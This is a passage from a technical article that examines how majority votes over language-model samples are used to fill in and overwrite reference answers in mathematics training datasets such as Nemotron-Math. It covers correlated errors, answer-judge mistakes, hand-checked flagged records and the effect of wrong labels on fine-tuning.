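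Even with a modest number of samples, sampling variation may be the smaller problem. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open models on 150 recent competition questions. Qwen3-30B's majority vote was right 84.0 percent of the time with 8 samples and 84.2 percent with 16. With 16 samples, accuracy was about three points higher for gpt-oss-20b and nearly two points lower for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B). On 150 questions, such differences could well be due to chance.

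### When there are many possible answers

Most mathematical questions have far more than two possible answers, which helps the vote because the right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and each of 20 wrong answers 4 percent of the time. The right answer then wins a vote of 32 samples outright about 80 percent of the time.

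*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. If the right answer's probability p is larger than the probability q of each wrong answer, the probability that a vote over m samples picks a wrong answer is at most the sum of exp(−m(√p − √q)²) over all the wrong answers. In the example above, this bound exceeds 1 for 32 samples, which is too loose to be useful, but for 100 samples it guarantees that the vote is correct at least 95 percent of the time.

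If any wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the probability of a correct vote is at most exp(−m(√q − √p)²), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time, with its other mistakes widely scattered. With 32 samples, the right answer still wins about a third of the time, but with 1,000 it wins only about 2 percent of the time. The pass rate is higher here than in the previous example, 30 percent against 20, but more samples make the vote converge on the wrong label.

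When a model's mistakes are scattered across different wrong answers, the right answer can be the most likely one even if the model is usually wrong. Scattering matters for this reason and is not a separate requirement for a correct vote.

### Independent samples with shared blind spots

For a given question, each sample is drawn at random and separately from the same model, which is all the independence these theorems require. But the samples share the model's training and its gaps, so across a collection of questions, their errors fall on the same ones.

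*Odds Law* (2026) models what voters have in common as a hidden factor that sets their chance of being right in each situation. With two options and an unlimited number of voters, the majority is wrong exactly when that chance is below one half, so its error rate is again the share of wrong modes. If the correlation between voters is c, the vote share of n voters is about as steady as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. This number describes how much the vote share varies, but does not by itself give the majority's accuracy.

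Repeated runs of a model can give almost identical answers. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 percent of the voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one did not improve accuracy for the group that the models represented worst. The paper describes the errors as "systematic rather than independent". The runs may still have been independent draws, but the assumption that each run is more likely to be right than wrong does not hold for every voter.

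### How often the majority is wrong

The share of false majorities rises steeply with difficulty. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems. The easiest set, MATH-500, contains 500 problems selected from MATH.

| Problems | Single answer right | 16-sample vote right | Vote wrong |
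|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% |

Voting roughly doubles accuracy on MATH-500 here. The right answer probably won many of those votes with less than half of the samples, as in the example with scattered mistakes. Four out of five labels on AIME 2024 would still be false, although the exact percentage is uncertain because that test has only 30 problems.

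Majority votes from larger models are wrong less often. On Ma and Zhang's questions, votes over 16 samples, the number used for Nemotron-Math, were wrong 30 percent of the time for R1-8B, 19 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 16 percent for Qwen3-30B. Dataset builders can choose an even stronger model, which will produce fewer false majorities on the same questions, but difficulty filters raise the proportion of questions on which current models fail.

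Voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on many questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote with a single sample on each of 198 hard science problems. Voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of the problems for a small Qwen model and on 66 percent for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because a few problems gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points. Theory predicts this pattern when the model's most common answer is wrong on many questions, because voting pushes each question towards being always right or always wrong. Despite the higher average, the voted answers would make poor labels for these problems, since about two-thirds of them are wrong.

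### Whether wrong answers scatter

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They cut off each worked solution three-quarters of the way through, had the model write a new ending, and recorded whether the final answer stayed the same. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of mathematics and science problems.

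But wrong answers often recurred too. For gpt-oss-120b, the model used to produce Nemotron-Math's labels, correct answers recurred 88 percent of the time and wrong ones 48 percent on problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. On AIME 2025 the rates were 96 and 62 percent. The smaller gpt-oss-20b repeated its wrong answers less often on all four sets. Each new ending follows from the first three-quarters of the original solution, including any mistakes there, so these rates probably overstate how often two samples written from scratch would make the same error.

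Iwase and colleagues use the difference to improve the vote by giving more weight to answers that recur. They prove that with two possible answers and unlimited samples, the weighted vote finds the right answer whenever that answer's share exceeds w/(c + w), where c and w are the rates at which correct and wrong answers recur. With gpt-oss-120b's average rates on the tournament problems, the threshold falls from 50 to about 35 percent. The method can therefore correct some cases where the most common answer is wrong and ordinary voting would make the error permanent, but not those where the right answer is rare.

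### What the vote share predicts

The vote share is the fraction of samples that give the majority-vote answer. Wang and colleagues treat it as a measure of stability. If 30 of 32 samples agree, another 32 will almost certainly produce the same majority answer, whether or not it is correct.

A vote share can still predict correctness if a model is usually more consistent when it is right. Ma and Zhang drew eight new samples after each 16-sample vote and recorded how many agreed with its result, so their data can be used to check this. Their percentages, averaged over the three models, imply the following error rates.

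| Fresh samples that match the vote | Share of cases | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 48.0% | 4% |
| 5 to 7 | 28.5% | 17% |
| 4 or fewer | 23.5% | 64% |

Agreement among sampled answers was strong evidence of correctness on these contests. The 4 percent rate comes from few questions, though, and given the uncertainty in Ma and Zhang's figures, the true value could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 percent. At 4 percent, unanimously confirmed votes would be about as reliable as the better forum answers.

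The rate does not carry over to harder questions. All eight fresh samples agreed with about 59 percent of the correct votes and 8 percent of the false ones, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Liao and colleagues tested a small model on AIME 2024, where 81 percent of its votes were false. If the same ratio held for that model, about 37 percent of its unanimously confirmed votes would still be wrong, and the ratio could be lower. Training can also eliminate the difference in agreement between correct and false votes. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model on its own votes for AIME 2025, its vote share approached 100 percent while almost all its labels remained false.

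Anyone who filters answers by vote share therefore has to measure the filter's error rate on questions with known correct answers. Those questions have to be about as hard for the model as the ones that need labels, because easier questions would make unanimous answers look much more reliable than they are.

### Checking the vote with programs

When the majority answer is wrong, the right answer is often missing from the samples. Ma and Zhang found it among the 16 samples in only 43 percent of these cases. In the other 57 percent, no method of choosing among the samples could have selected it.

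The researchers therefore tried replacing majority-vote answers based on eight additional attempts at each question. They changed an answer only if enough of these attempts agreed on a different one, with the threshold set between five and eight. When the additional attempts were ordinary samples from the same model, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points with a threshold of five and by 0.1 with a threshold of six. Seven or more of these samples never agreed on a different answer. When the majority vote was wrong, the new samples usually split among several answers, and in 31 percent of cases at least five of them repeated the vote's wrong answer.

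Ma and Zhang got better results when they asked the model to write Python code that computed the answer, for example by searching through every case, and then ran the code. With a threshold of six matching outputs, this corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.8 but made 0.7 correct votes wrong. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, running a set of programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict what the same programs would print changed no votes. This result rests on only five distinct questions.

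Liao and colleagues gave extra weight to samples that a program had confirmed. Accuracy with 16 samples rose from 19.2 to 20.8 percent on AIME 2024 and from 49.4 to 51.5 percent on AMC, but only from 65.0 to 65.5 percent on MATH-500. Code removes arithmetic errors and can replace a faulty counting argument with an actual count. It doesn't help if the model misreads the problem and writes a program for the wrong question, and many questions are hard to turn into a short calculation. In more than a quarter of Ma and Zhang's cases with a false majority, fewer than five of the eight programs produced a usable answer.

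### Votes from different models

On Ma and Zhang's questions, different models made somewhat different mistakes. When a model's majority vote was wrong, at least five of eight fresh samples from the same model repeated the wrong answer in 31 percent of cases. Samples from a less accurate model did so in 22 percent of cases, and samples from a more accurate model in 17 percent. These figures have wide margins of error and come from somewhat different sets of questions, but a second model seems to be a better check than more samples from the first.

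Agreement between different models is still far from an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same answer. Among 71 models on a leaderboard called Helm, their wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Wrong answers matched more often when the models came from the same developer. They also matched more often between accurate models from different developers, so as models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors is the same.

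These percentages may overstate how often models would make the same mistake on free-answer mathematics questions. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong options, and its writer may have designed one to be tempting, whereas a free-answer question allows more different wrong answers. A wrong answer key can also inflate the percentages, because two models that both solve the problem correctly are counted as making the same mistake.

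Shared errors limit the accuracy of a vote, even among very many models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the limit for equally accurate models on questions with two possible answers. In its mathematical model, whether each language model errs depends on a hidden score, and these scores are correlated across models. If each language model is right 80 percent of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the vote's error rate levels off at about 12 percent as more models are added, compared with 20 percent for a single model.

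A vote among different models can also be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 70 percent of the time would be right about 95 percent of the time. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, though that is easy to achieve with 15 models and a short list of options, and the vote doesn't show which model to believe.

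Ma and Zhang's results on mathematics support the same conclusion. R1-8B's vote was right 69.6 percent of the time. Allowing at least five of eight samples from Qwen3-30B to replace its answer raised this to 83.6 percent, but Qwen3-30B's eight samples alone were right 84.0 percent of the time. Combining the two stronger models gave at best a small gain over Qwen3-30B, which chance could explain. A builder who has one clearly better model should generally use its vote directly and treat a weaker model's disagreement as a reason to recheck the question.

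If a builder combines models, near-copies should not count as separate voters. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, takes a vote within each family of related models and then gives each family one vote. Eight related models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 carry about as much information as 1.1 independent voters, but a flat vote would give them eight votes. The builder also chooses how large a majority to require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models and uses it to set the threshold when accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one are not equally harmful. For a training set, storing a false label may well do more harm than losing a question.

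Near-unanimity among many models can reveal mistakes in an answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Agreement this strong was rare. On most of the questions that every model got wrong, the key was right, and the models' answers often still clustered on one wrong option.

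## Rules for overwriting a forum answer with the models' majority

Overwriting a forum answer with a majority-vote answer is riskier than filling in a missing one. Both can add a false label, but overwriting also discards an answer that may have been correct and that came from a person rather than from the model that cast the votes. OpenMathReasoning only filled in missing answers, while Nemotron-Math also overwrote existing ones.

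### Filling gaps in OpenMathReasoning

Moshkov and colleagues left every extracted forum answer as it was. They used the majority vote, counted over all the solutions they had, only for the 90,000 problems without an extracted answer and the 260,000 converted proofs. They generated extra solutions for harder problems only when they already knew the answer, so hard problems whose labels depended entirely on the vote got no extra solutions.

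DeepSeek-R1 wrote 4.2 million of the 5.2 million solutions, so it probably outvoted QwQ-32B on most problems where the two models differed. Moshkov and colleagues also cut solutions off at 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text), so longer solutions had no final answer and were not counted in the vote. This favours answers that the models can reach in fewer tokens, including wrong ones.

In fine-tuning, a wrong majority answer does more damage than a wrong forum answer. Few solutions may match the forum's mistake and pass the filter, but some solutions always match the majority answer, because it is the most common answer among them. If 16 of 32 solutions agree on a false answer and it becomes the reference, all 16 pass the filter.

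If the majority votes were wrong 16 to 30 percent of the time, as Ma and Zhang's 16-sample votes were, between 14,000 and 27,000 of the 90,000 filled gaps would contain false answers. The true number could be lower, since forum questions may be easier than contest questions, and the upper rate comes from a small model.

When NVIDIA reused the AoPS problems for Nemotron-Math, it removed all the converted proofs. *Dataset construction*, a page of the dataset's documentation, gives the reason: "we found them to be low quality".

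### The rule in Nemotron-Math

For each problem, Du and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write 16 solutions at its high reasoning setting, which makes the model work longest. In eight of the attempts it could run Python code. An answer judge then compared each final answer with the forum's, and the result determined the reference answer:

- If the thread had no extracted answer, the majority-vote answer filled the gap.
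- If at least one of the 16 samples agreed with the forum answer, the forum answer stayed.
- If no sample agreed with it, the majority-vote answer replaced it.

Finally, the judge compared every solution with the chosen reference answer, and Du and colleagues discarded the solutions that did not match.

The rule keeps a forum answer if a single sample out of 16 matches it, even when the other 15 agree on something else. This is useful when the model can find the right answer but usually gives a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports a hard science problem on which voting lowered a small model's chance of a right answer by 47 percentage points, so the model must have been right in at least 47% of its single attempts. At least one of 16 attempts would almost certainly match a correct forum answer to such a question, so the rule would keep that answer although the majority was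 wrong.

The same rule can also keep wrong forum answers. In the example with two dice, it would keep a forum answer of 2/9 because two of the eight samples made the same mistake, even though the correct answer got the most votes.

If no sample matches the forum answer, the rule replaces it, whether 15 samples agree on an alternative or the most common alternative has only three votes. The documentation mentions no minimum number of usable answers, so if 12 of the 16 attempts end without an answer, the decision rests on the other four. A model that is right in 20 percent of its completed attempts would then fail to match a correct forum answer 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if all 16 attempts were usable.

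Du and colleagues report that they inspected replacements by hand and found the forum answers "typically noisy or incomplete" and the majority-vote answers more reliable. They do not say how many cases they inspected, what share of the replacements were bad, or how many replacements they made in total. Anyone with the data can count the replacements from the flag in each record. Seven of the first ten released records carry the flag, but those ten are not a random sample. An unflagged record may have kept its forum answer or never had one.

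Du and colleagues chose the reference answers before they removed easy questions. This order helps the difficulty filter remove easy questions that had wrong forum answers, because their pass rates are high once those answers are replaced. But the filter also removes many of the rule's most reliable corrections. The replacement answers that remain belong to questions on which low-effort attempts fail fairly often, so their error rate is probably higher than that of all the replacement answers together.

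### How often the rule makes a mistake

If each of the 16 samples has a chance h of matching the forum answer, the rule overwrites that answer with probability (1 − h)¹⁶, whether the answer is right or wrong. When h is 5 percent, the rule overwrites 44 percent of correct answers (0.95¹⁶) and keeps 56 percent of wrong ones. Running half of the samples with Python changes this very little. If the model matches the forum answer 10 percent of the time with Python and never without it, the probability of overwriting is 43 percent.

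Assuming the question has one right answer and the judge is reliable, any answer that replaces a correct forum answer is wrong. If any sample had been right, it would have matched the forum answer, and the rule would have kept the forum answer.

How much to trust a replacement therefore depends on how well the model does on the question. The table below covers 1,000 forum answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, on the assumption that the model gives the forum's particular wrong answer 1 percent of the time.

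| Model's chance of the right answer | Right answers overwritten | Wrong answers overwritten | Share of overwritten answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 85 | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 25 | 85 | 77% |
| 10% | 167 | 85 | 34% |
| 5% | 396 | 85 | 18% |
| 2% | 651 | 85 | 12% |

On questions that the model rarely solves, even total disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the forum's answer is wrong. If all 85 replacements of wrong answers were correct, the rule would still reduce false labels only where the model's chance of giving the right answer is above about 14 percent.

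A collection contains both easy and hard questions. Suppose the model has a 60 percent chance of answering each of 800 questions correctly and a 5 percent chance on each of the other 200, and that 10 percent of the forum answers in each group are wrong. The rule then corrects about 68 wrong answers in the easier group and replaces about 79 correct ones in the harder group. It also replaces 17 wrong answers in the harder group, probably mostly with other wrong answers. The number of false labels hardly changes, from 100 to between 94 and 111, but most are now in the harder group, where a builder has the fewest other ways to find them.

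Du and colleagues do not report how the model's success rates are distributed, but their figures imply an average. They kept 904,000 high-effort solutions to 85,000 AoPS problems, so with 16 attempts per problem, about 66 percent of attempts matched the reference answer. For Stack Exchange problems, about 52 percent did. An attempt can fail to match because it was wrong, because the reference answer was wrong, or because the judge missed an equivalence. Both averages are well above the 14 percent threshold, so most replacements may well be sound, as the manual inspection suggests. But an average of 52 percent can still include a large group of questions that the model almost never solves, and most of the rule's wrong replacements fall in that group.

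Wrong replacements also add more incorrect solutions to the training data than wrong forum answers left in place. Nemotron-Math has 48 attempts at each problem, eight for each of six combinations of reasoning effort and Python use. A wrong forum answer that the model reproduces 5 percent of the time would add two or three matching solutions, compared with about 19 for a wrong majority answer that it gives 40 percent of the time.

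### Flagged records checked by hand

Some of the released replacements are short enough to check without a model. In one, triangles AMB and AMC lie on opposite sides of their shared side AM. The question gives the angles BAM = 30°, BMA = 110°, CAM = 20° and CMA = 150°, and asks for the angles of triangle BMC. The stored forum answer was 100° at M, 40° at B and 10° at C, which cannot be right because they add up to only 150°. The 40° and 10° are the third angles of the two original triangles, which suggests that somebody stopped one step early or that the extractor took the wrong line.

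The majority-vote answer was 100°, 60° and 20°, which is correct. The angle at M is 360° − 110° − 150° = 100°. By the law of sines, MB is (sin 30°/sin 40°) AM, or 0.778 AM, and MC is (sin 20°/sin 10°) AM, or 1.970 AM. A triangle with those two sides and 100° between them has angles of 60° at B and 20° at C. The record stayed in the dataset because only 12 of 16 low-effort attempts matched the new answer. A 13th match would have pushed the pass rate above the 0.8 limit.

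Another flagged question asks for the greatest n for which a²x + 6ay + 36z = n has no solution in natural numbers, where a is greater than 1 and shares no factor with 6. The forum answer was 5a² + 30a − 37, and the replacement is 5a² + 30a − 36. For a = 5, the equation is 25x + 30y + 36z = n, and the two answers are 238 and 239. But 238 has a solution, since 4 × 25 + 30 + 3 × 36 = 238. For 239, z would have to be 4, because 25x + 30y is a multiple of 5 and z = 9 is already too large. That leaves 5x + 6y = 19, which has no solution. Every number above 239 has a solution, so the forum answer was too low by one.

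This correction depends on counting zero as a natural number, which not all mathematicians do. If x, y and z must be at least 1, the answer is 6a² + 36a, and both the forum's answer and the replacement are wrong. The model's attempts may have split over whether to include zero. Five of eight low-effort attempts with Python matched the stored answer, but none of the 16 medium-effort attempts did. Adding "including zero" to the question would be a better repair.

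The replacement also looks right in a question about five permutations of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, written as rows with columns a, b and c. The released preview cuts the question short, but it appears to ask for the largest and smallest possible sums of the three column products. The forum and the majority agree on a maximum of 276, which is 3⁵ + 2⁵ + 1, but the forum gave a minimum of 63 where the majority gave 60. The product of the three column products is always 6⁵ = 7,776, so their sum is at least three times the cube root of 7,776, or about 59.4. The rows (3, 1, 2), (1, 3, 2), (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) give column products of 18, 18 and 24, which sum to 60.

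The rule made a needless replacement in a question about the integral of 4t√(t(1 − t))/(x − 4t) from t = 0 to t = 1. The two stored formulas look unrelated:

Forum: π(3√x + √(x − 4)) / (2(√x + √(x − 4))³)

Majority: (π/16)(x² − x√(x² − 4x) − 2x − 2)

To compare the two formulas, let u = √x and v = √(x − 4). Since u² − v² = 4, dividing by u + v is the same as multiplying by (u − v)/4, so the forum's formula equals π(3u + v)(u − v)³/128. The product (3u + v)(u − v)³ expands to 3u⁴ − 8u³v + 6u²v² − v⁴. Substituting x for u² and x − 4 for v² gives 8(x² − 2x − 2 − x√(x² − 4x)), and multiplying by π/128 gives the majority's formula. The forum's answer and its replacement are both correct.

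Three of these four records appear to be corrections, and one is an unnecessary change. Four records are too few to estimate an error rate, and these are not typical, because questions that are easy to check by hand are probably also easier for the model.

### Errors by the answer judge

The integral shows how the rule depends on the judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It is instructed to explain its reasoning briefly, answer yes or no, and "only perform trivial simplifications". One worked example compares 71 with 12√35 as the value of √(7!). The verdict of "no" is correct, since 12√35 is about 70.99, but the stated reason is that the expression is "non-trivial to simplify". This encourages the judge to treat two answers as different whenever it cannot easily see that they are equal.

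Du and colleagues had reason to want a strict judge, because a model asked to do long algebra in a few sentences may make mistakes and end up accepting a wrong answer. The worked examples do cover common differences in form, such as 3/2 and 1.5, reordered factors, and an expression that matches one of the lettered options. The judge also treats an incomplete list as different from a complete one. This helps when a forum reply gives only some of the solutions, because all 16 samples may include the missing ones, and the rule then replaces the incomplete answer.

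A false "different" verdict is dangerous because the judge can repeat it in all 16 comparisons. Samples from one model often contain the answer in the same form, so the judge makes nearly the same comparison each time. If its mistakes were independent, it would almost never miss a true match all 16 times.

The rule is also sensitive to false "same" verdicts, since one is enough to keep a wrong forum answer. If the judge wrongly labels 1 percent of different answers "same", at random, a wrong forum answer has about a 15 percent chance of being kept after 16 comparisons for that reason alone. With an error rate of 5 percent, the chance is 56 percent.

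Replacing a correct formula with an equivalent one keeps the reference answer correct, but the judge may reject correct attempts in the forum's form when it compares all the attempts with the new reference. The pass rate then falls, and the question appears harder than it is. A second comparison with a computer algebra program, or evaluating both formulas at a few values of x, would have caught the unnecessary replacement of the integral's answer. At x = 4, for example, both formulas give 3π/8.

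Du and colleagues do not specify how they grouped equivalent answers in the vote. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a method for a different kind of data, questions written by a language model about long documents. The developers generated eight solutions for each question and grouped the answers by exact match or with a language-model judge. They then kept the answer with the shortest reasoning in the largest group.

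### Stricter rules

A builder who distrusts both the forum answer and the majority answer can drop the question. This shrinks the dataset but does not require the model to be right. The next table compares overwriting with dropping whenever no sample matches the forum answer. It uses the same assumptions as before, with 1,000 forum answers of which 100 are wrong.

| Model's chance of the right answer | False labels after overwriting | False labels after dropping | Questions left after dropping |
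|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 915 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 890 |
| 5% | 41% | 2.9% | 519 |
| 2% | 67% | 5.6% | 263 |

The overwriting column counts every replacement of a wrong forum answer as correct, which is far too generous in the last two rows. Even so, overwriting is clearly worse on all but the easiest questions. Dropping reduces the error rate whenever the model gives the right answer more often than it repeats the forum's mistake, a much weaker requirement than the 14 percent threshold for overwriting. But the questions it removes tend to be the hard ones, which developers most want to keep.

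The builder could instead overwrite only when enough samples agree on the same alternative. Suppose the forum answer is correct, and each sample has a 5 percent chance of matching it and a 30 percent chance of giving the model's most common wrong answer. Requiring nine of the 16 samples to agree on the replacement cuts the chance of a false overwrite from 44 percent to under 2 percent. This rule also corrects fewer wrong forum answers, about 62 of every 100 instead of 85 on questions that the model solves 60 percent of the time. The threshold does not help when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If that answer comes up 80 percent of the time, the chance of a false overwrite remains about 44 percent.

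Ma and Zhang measured how much a stricter rule for overwriting answers reduces the gain in accuracy, but the answers they overwrote were a model's majority votes rather than forum answers. They required at least six usable results out of eight and a single leading answer with a large enough share of them. When the model wrote programs, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points if all the usable results had to agree, compared with 2.6 points if six outputs had to match. With 33 more questions, the gain from requiring full agreement was 1.64 points. Asking the model to judge the answers helped much less, raising accuracy by only 0.1 points on each of the earlier sets of questions when all the judgments had to reject the original answer and accept the same alternative.

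The same trade-off applies to keeping a forum answer. If at least two of the 16 samples have to match it instead of one, the chance of keeping a wrong answer that the model reproduces 5 percent of the time falls from 56 to 19 percent. But the chance of rejecting a correct answer that the model reaches 20 percent of the time rises from 3 to 14 percent.

An even stricter rule keeps a question only if every solution matches the stored answer. Three solutions per problem are enough, and Du and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, a dataset of 103,000 problems, has three from DeepSeek-R1 for each. A wrong stored answer that the model reproduces 5 percent of the time would pass about once in 8,000 cases. A correct stored answer would pass 73 percent of the time if the model solves the question in 90 percent of attempts, but only 22 percent of the time if it solves it in 60 percent. The rule therefore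 produces clean labels for questions the model can already solve.

Moshkov and colleagues used a similar rule in their 2026 olympiad system for written proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Two versions of their model gave eight judgments each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 rated it complete and correct. If each judgment of a correct proof had an independent 90 percent chance of being favourable, this rule would accept only 19 percent of correct proofs. Such a low rate was workable because the system kept generating and revising proofs, whereas a dataset has only one forum answer per question. More judgments would not remove mistakes that the judges share. The system and a separate panel of models both estimated its final score at about 32 points out of 42, but the official graders awarded 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the models gave too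 much credit.

A model can also read several solutions and choose the best one instead of counting votes. To train models for this, Moshkov and colleagues showed QwQ-32B between two and 16 solution summaries at a time, including at least one correct and one incorrect. They collected a million choices and kept the 565,000 that were correct according to the dataset's reference answers. Most of those answers came from a vote, and on those questions a model trained this way learns to prefer the majority's answer. It is therefore a doubtful tool for correcting the same labels.

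Some answers can be ruled out without a vote because they fail a condition that every correct answer must meet. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that this check never removes a correct answer and never makes one lose a vote it would have won. In one of its examples, a model makes 16 attempts, of which nine give the same inadmissible answer and seven give the correct one. The wrong answer wins the ordinary vote, but after the check only the correct answer is left. If the check removes every answer, the original winner must have been wrong.

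The same check works on forum answers. The angles of a triangle must add up to 180°, so a builder could have rejected 100°, 40° and 10° without generating any solutions. An answer can pass the check and still be wrong. The forum's answer to the question about a²x + 6ay + 36z = n had the right form but was off by one. Failing the check guarantees that an answer is wrong only if the condition follows strictly from the question. A language model asked whether an answer "looks possible" may reject a correct one, so the builder would have to measure how often that happens.

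Builders can also wait until training to decide whether to replace a label. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) proposes replacing it only if the majority answer stays the same during training and its share of the samples keeps rising.

### Nemotron-Math's results and the change of teacher

Models trained on Nemotron-Math did much better than models trained on OpenMathReasoning, but this does not show that overwriting helped. Du and colleagues selected 50,000 AoPS problems that appear in both datasets and, for each problem, took the same number of solutions from each dataset, 264,000 per dataset in total. They also made a mixed set with half of its solutions from each dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on each of the three sets and measured its average accuracy in single attempts without Python.

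| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Harvard-MIT tournaments, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Math | 81.0% | 77.1% | 63.2% |
| Half from each | 76.5% | 66.3% | 55.7% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 71.0% | 59.4% | 49.3% |

The comparison holds the problems and the number of solutions constant but changes the teacher. Nemotron-Math's solutions came from gpt-oss-120b, and OpenMathReasoning's came from an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. The two models differ in accuracy and style, and either difference could affect what the student learns. Before this training, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 81.3, 71.7 and 57.3 percent on the same tests, although with slightly different sampling settings, so fine-tuning on OpenMathReasoning seems to have made it worse. Wrong labels could have contributed, but a poor match between the student and the teacher's style seems at least as likely a cause.

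The matching method also excludes many of the questions that the rule changed. If no DeepSeek-R1 solution reached the forum's answer, OpenMathReasoning has no solution to that question, so the comparison leaves it out. An overwritten question can appear only if DeepSeek-R1 reached the forum's answer and gpt-oss-120b missed it in all 16 attempts. If the updated solutions still had to match the original forum answers, such questions are probably rare, and most of the gain must have come from questions with the same label in both datasets.

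Du and colleagues also replaced half of the AoPS solutions with solutions to Stack Exchange problems and tested the model on 976 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. Accuracy at high reasoning effort rose from 12.2 to 13.6 percent without Python and from 22.5 to 24.7 percent with it. Results on the contest questions stayed about the same or improved slightly in most settings. The labels were evidently good enough for the new problems to be useful, but this experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels either, because it has no version with the original forum answers.

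A cleaner experiment would keep the same teacher and problems and change only the reference answers. The builders could train one model on solutions that match the original forum answers, another on solutions that match the answers after overwriting, and a third with the disputed questions removed. Most questions would be the same in all three sets, so the models might differ only slightly, and the builders should also test them on the kinds of problems the rule affects most. A direct audit would be cheaper. Experts could estimate the share of correct replacements to within about 7 percentage points by checking about 200 randomly chosen flagged records.

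Later NVIDIA datasets have changed the solutions more than the reference answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took most of their short-answer mathematics questions from Nemotron-Math and an earlier NVIDIA collection. They used two DeepSeek-V3.2 models to generate 3.7 million new solutions but describe no new reference answers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reuses this data, and *Nemotron 3 Super* also updated its competition mathematics data with solutions from newer teacher models.

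Yang and colleagues do not specify whether the new solutions had to match the old reference answers. If they had to, the builders would have discarded correct solutions from a newer model wherever the majority answer from gpt-oss-120b was wrong. The builders could also use the new solutions to check the old labels with little extra work, because they have already generated them. They could start with the flagged questions on which most of the new solutions contradict the stored answer.

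## What wrong reference answers do to training

A wrong answer that these rules miss or introduce normally stays in the dataset throughout training. In fine-tuning, the filter then keeps solutions that repeat the mistake and discards correct ones, as in the dice example. Reinforcement learning rewards the mistake directly, so a larger share of the model's attempts may match the wrong label the next time the question comes up.

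### Fine-tuning on wrong solutions

Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2024) concluded in *OpenMathInstruct-2* that accuracy after fine-tuning holds up with as much as 20 percent bad data, though the paper's workshop abstract limits this claim to large datasets. They had a large Llama model write solutions to 6,500 problems from MATH and fine-tuned a much smaller one on them, then corrupted 10, 20, 40 or 80 percent of the training data. The bad data consisted of either solutions that had been filtered out for a wrong answer or correct solutions paired with unrelated questions.

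Removing solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning did not help either. Four filters removed between 6 and 12 percent of the solutions, and accuracy stayed between 43.0 and 43.8 percent, compared with 43.6 percent without a filter. The filters were crude, though. The researchers read 20 of the removed solutions and judged only about 60 percent to be wrong.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained models on only wrong answers. They sampled 16 solutions from Qwen3-4B for each of 3,000 problems in DAPO-Math-17K, yielding 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. On five mathematics tests, models fine-tuned on the incorrect set reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on the correct set. The models did not simply memorise the wrong answers, since Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems rose from about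 13 percent to 34.6 percent after training on incorrect solutions, and to 36.4 percent after training on correct ones. Yu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to work through a problem at length, which a solution with one slip demonstrates almost as well as a perfect one.

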